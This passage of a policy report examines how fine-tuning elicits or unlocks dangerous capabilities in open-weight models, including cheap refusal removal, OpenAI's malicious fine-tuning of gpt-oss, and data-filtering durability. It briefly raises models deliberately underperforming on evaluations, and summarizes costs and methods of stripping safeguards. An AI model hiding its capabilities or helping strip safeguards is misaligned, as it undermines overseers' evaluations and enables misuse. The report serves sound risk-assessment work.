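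Evaluators could usefully compare the model with a password-locked copy. If their procedure can't unlock the copy, a flat curve for the original is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. A flat curve is more informative if the procedure does unlock the copy, though natural weaknesses may be harder to correct than a password lock. Redwood Research notes that this check works only up to a level of performance that someone has already observed.

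The rule can't exclude a flaw that both data sets share, an ability that would begin to appear at 10,000 examples, or a model that resists on exactly the tasks that matter. It also doesn't separate elicitation from teaching, so some of the 41-point gain in the expert series could be new learning. Reporting the whole curve helps with that problem, because readers can look up the result at the dose a particular user could realistically give.

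### What official guidance asks for

In its 2024 guidance, METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning to improve instruction following, tool use and the ability to act independently, without specifying how many examples or updates to use. Its stopping rule is based on types of failure. Evaluators fix every spurious failure they find on a set of practice tasks, then continue until they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important ones if new types keep appearing. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

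The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, check for leaks between training and test data, and report negative results. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Its list of elicitation techniques includes prompts, tools, repeated attempts and software that guides the model through a task, but not fine-tuning, so an evaluation could use every listed technique without fine-tuning the model on a single example.

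The EU has a more formal requirement in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market and lighter tests at other times. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code as requiring full evaluations to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. It lists fine-tuning as one example. A developer can't match the capabilities of likely misusers without estimating how much training they could do, but the summarized requirement sets no amount. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which is based on the Code, similarly calls for state-of-the-art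 elicitation and appropriate safety margins.

The Future of Life Institute also compared what eight developers had reported by November 2025. Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI used helpful-only versions and other custom training for GPT-5, but did not specify which tests it used them in. The entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro lists prompting, tools and repeated attempts, but no fine-tuning. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of elicitation methods.

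The comparison includes the number of repeated attempts, such as 12 per hacking challenge for GPT-5 and 10 to 50 in Gemini's cybersecurity tests, but no equivalent number for fine-tuning. Evaluators evidently accept that a score after 12 attempts differs from a score after one, and the same reasoning applies to the number of fine-tuning examples.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published guidance that comes closer to recommending that evaluators report a dose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poor elicitation and overfitting can both distort estimates of what a model can do. It recommends that evaluators who improve their procedure step by step record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which produces a dose-response curve if each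 change is a larger set of training examples.

The network also acknowledges that outside evaluators often have little money, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. An evaluator could save money by testing only a short series of small doses, provided they report the largest dose tested. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada contributed to the network's guidance, says that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. For a low score after fine-tuning, that information has to include the number of examples, where they came from, and whether the curve had begun to rise at any point.

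## What the curves imply for open-weight models

A company that keeps its model's weights private can limit how much fine-tuning its customers do, or not allow any. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download, and from then on has no control over the dose. Many people therefore argue that a model's behavior on release is a poor guide to its risk. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

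1. Anyone can fine-tune published weights.
2. A dose that costs almost nothing removes a model's refusals.
3. Nobody can recall the weights after other people have downloaded them.
4. Developers should therefore judge the risk of a release by what the model can do after tampering.

### How well the premises hold

Few people have the hardware to fine-tune the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a review of its successor. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 5.6 terabytes, so just holding them takes 70 H100s, AI processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But one person with enough hardware can publish the altered weights for everyone else. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight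 LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

The second premise has strong support. In 2023, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In April 2026, researchers from several institutions published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a much more capable open model. According to a summary titled *Kimi K2.5*, one tester spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours of work to cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its main abilities. The higher price doesn't necessarily mean a higher half-effect dose, because each training step costs more on a larger model.

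For some tasks, no fine-tuning is needed. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports defeating a leading open-weight model's refusals without any fine-tuning. Needing many fine-tuning examples to change a model's behavior would therefore not by itself show that the model is safe.

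The third premise is true, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A safer later version doesn't replace the copies people already have. The provider of a closed model can restrict access or withdraw it, but a developer who publishes weights needs a safety estimate that holds for as long as people use the model, including against fine-tuning methods not yet invented. The risk does fall over time in one way, because attackers have less reason to use an old model once better ones are available.

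The conclusion follows for deliberate misuse but is incomplete, because "after tampering" could mean after training on ten examples or spending a million dollars on training.

### Willingness and knowledge

Removing a model's refusals takes very few fine-tuning examples, while the number needed to add dangerous skill depends on what the model already knows. Public debate often confuses the two. A model that complies with every request but lacks the knowledge will give wrong answers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that models from mid-2025 frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a laboratory study, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

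*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness and knowledge separately in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Willingness was the share of dangerous questions that a model helped with, and knowledge was its accuracy on the harmless multiple-choice questions of WMDP. The product of the two estimates the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much this product changes when someone removes the safeguards.

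The original Llama models typically complied with questions about biological weapons less than 5% of the time. After Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards, compliance was as high as 95%. One of their methods was fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on WMDP-Bio, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

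At 5% compliance, the product would be 0.03 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, so tests of the released versions would show almost no difference. At 95% compliance, it would be 0.52 and 0.81. This is good evidence for the open-weight argument's conclusion, because better refusals in the larger models hide the growth in what they know.

The true gap may grow even faster with size. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. The smallest Llama beats that score by only 9 points and the largest by 39, so the product probably overstates what the smallest model could contribute to real harm.

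The product also leaves out damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models' accuracy on harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Removing the refusal direction from the weights, which takes no training, caused almost no loss. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the product would be too high if models know less about dangerous questions than about the harmless ones in the test. They used only one harmful data set of one size, so their results show how large the response is at that size but not how few examples are needed to start it.

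### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement-learning software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

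They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals to nearly 0% with little loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialized questions, including some about finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

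The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one long-form test, the released model had scored zero because it refused every question, and the fine-tuned model outscored human experts. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. With browsing, it was about level with o3 across four outside tests and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open model.

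Fine-tuning on hacking tasks improved performance very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of using repeated attempts added no more than four percentage points.

The difference between biology and hacking fits the distinction between willingness and knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and the browser didn't help much with them, so what remained was the small effect of training on the skill itself. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Training on a few hundred challenges was unlikely to fix these failures in a model already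 trained extensively in such work.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either subject, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

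The study is much more informative than a test of refusals, but its fine-tuning dose has weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and missed some skills, that their software for guiding the model was simple, and that further pretraining could have added knowledge. Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach missing facts.

Wallace and colleagues offer some evidence that missing knowledge wasn't the problem. OpenAI had roughly halved several collections of biological text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. However, halving the text on a subject leaves most of its facts somewhere in the data. Wallace and colleagues also did not try adding back the documents that OpenAI's filters had removed entirely, which an attacker could do.

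Testing a single very large dose is enough if the model stays safely below the danger level, since a smaller dose would presumably do less. If the model exceeds that level, the developer also needs to know whether getting there took $1,000 or $1 million, because that determines how many people could do it.

### What missing knowledge costs to restore

AI developers have sometimes justified publishing weights on the grounds that they filtered dangerous material from the pretraining data, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how durable such filtering is in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied ESM-2, a family of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins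 made the models meaningfully worse at tasks involving viruses, especially viruses that infect humans. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost that rose with model size to about $80 for the largest model.

The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained held out much longer when measured in training steps, but the computing was cheap there too. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so their 10,000-step attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters used about

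$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in about nine hours. At $3 an hour, that is $26. Resistance to 10,000 steps on a small model therefore shows only that the skill dose costs more than a few tens of dollars.

| Model | Aim of the fine-tuning | Computing cost | Result |
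|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Remove refusals | Under $0.20 | Harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Remove refusals | Under $500 | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% |
| Filtered 6.9-billion-parameter language model | Restore biology knowledge | About $26 (estimate above) | Still substantially resistant |
| ESM-2, largest versions | Restore knowledge of viral proteins | About $80 | Lost performance restored |
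| gpt-oss-120b | Add biology skill | Budget in the millions | About level with o3 on outside tests |
| gpt-oss-120b | Add hacking skill | Budget in the millions | No clear improvement |

Computing cost is a poor measure of the skill dose. Restoring knowledge of viral proteins was cheap because the researchers had the right sequences and the models were small. An attacker without suitable data has to find or create it, and Wallace and colleagues think assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. The number and quality of relevant examples probably limit such an attacker more than computing cost does.

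### A comparison from a 2026 release

The closest equivalent to OpenAI's study for a 2026 model is Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October. According to Maier, the model's hacking ability rose steadily with further training, although Moonshot hadn't tried to teach it. The company traced the increase to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material from the version it planned to publish.

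Moonshot then tested whether each version could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software within three attempts. The version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the public version on 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, according to Constantin. The filtering therefore prevented 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth, so most of the ability evidently came with general programming skill.

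Moonshot's comparison measures the effect of removing the data, whereas OpenAI's measured what an attacker could add. To connect the two, someone would have to fine-tune the public version on security tasks and record how many examples it takes to close the 9.5-point gap. Nobody has published that dose-response curve, but the number could well be small because the model already solves most of the tasks.

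### Measuring against what is already available

One reply to the open-weight argument is that a release matters only if it adds to what people can already do. An attacker gains little from a new open model if an equally capable one already exists. OpenAI and Moonshot both relied partly on this reasoning. Moonshot says it does not want open weights to extend the limits of hacking ability.

By this standard, Moonshot's modest reduction was important because it put the public version of Kimi below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered version would have scored above it. Judged by absolute ability, though, a model that succeeds on 81% of real exploit tasks is still a very capable hacking tool.

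A fair comparison also requires giving each model the same dose of fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, which they acknowledge understates what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors, so fine-tuning them too would strengthen OpenAI's case for release.

The main weakness of this reply is that the baseline rises with every release. If each of ten models scores 3 points above the best earlier one, no single release adds much, but together they add 30. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk. The baseline has already risen quickly. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one hacking test at the end of 2025. In the US and UK government test, Kimi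 K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. It did better than GLM-5.2, another open model, but worse than the best US models, which averaged 28.5.

Closed models are also an imperfect baseline because their providers can block requests and suspend accounts. Moonshot points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, but an attacker can use a downloaded model's abilities more freely.

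### Closed models with fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models without seeing the weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief based on experiments by Qi and colleagues, argues that these services bring the risk of closed models much closer to that of open models. It advises policymakers to focus more on how people use models, sharing information and reducing risk than on whether a model is open or closed.

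A small dose of fine-tuning can remove refusals from both open-weight and closed models, but the provider of a closed model can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and refuse to run it. Checking the data for harmful content isn't enough, since ten examples with no harmful content also weakened refusals. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) therefore tests an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. In more than 1,400 audits covering eight kinds of attack, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

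At those rates, if 100 of every 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch 56 and miss 44. It would also flag 999 harmless jobs, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. That would leave a provider with a lot of work, but it could still investigate the flagged jobs and withdraw a dangerous model later. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so the second premise of the open-weight argument applies to fine-tuning services, but the first and third do not.

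### Benefits of open weights

Open weights also have benefits, some for safety. Dombrowski and colleagues list privacy for users who run models on their own computers, adaptation to particular tasks, and research. Experiments that edit a model's activations or count its trained parameters need the weights, so much of what researchers know about how refusals work comes from open models. Moonshot adds that defenders can use a capable open model to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

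These benefits can justify accepting some risk, but they don't make the tampered model less capable. The benefits also depend on who acts first. For example, a model that finds flaws in old software helps defenders only if they repair the flaws before an attacker uses the same model to exploit them.

### Rules on modified models

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model can take on the legal duties of its provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, that is equivalent to over 3 trillion tokens of further training. Ten examples of 500 tokens, used five times each, come to 25,000 tokens, less than a hundred-millionth of that amount. A person can remove a model's refusals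 while staying far below the cutoff, though it may still be a reasonable way to decide who has to document a model.

Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original developer. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, safeguards for models in that class should be robust enough against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. The Code doesn't specify how large an attack the safeguards should withstand.

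The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some of them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also from 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The act counts later fine-tuning toward that total, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples adds almost nothing.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who offers it as a service to the public in China, and their rules on training data cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Someone who fine-tunes an open model on ten examples has to comply if they offer it to the public there, but not if they only use it privately.
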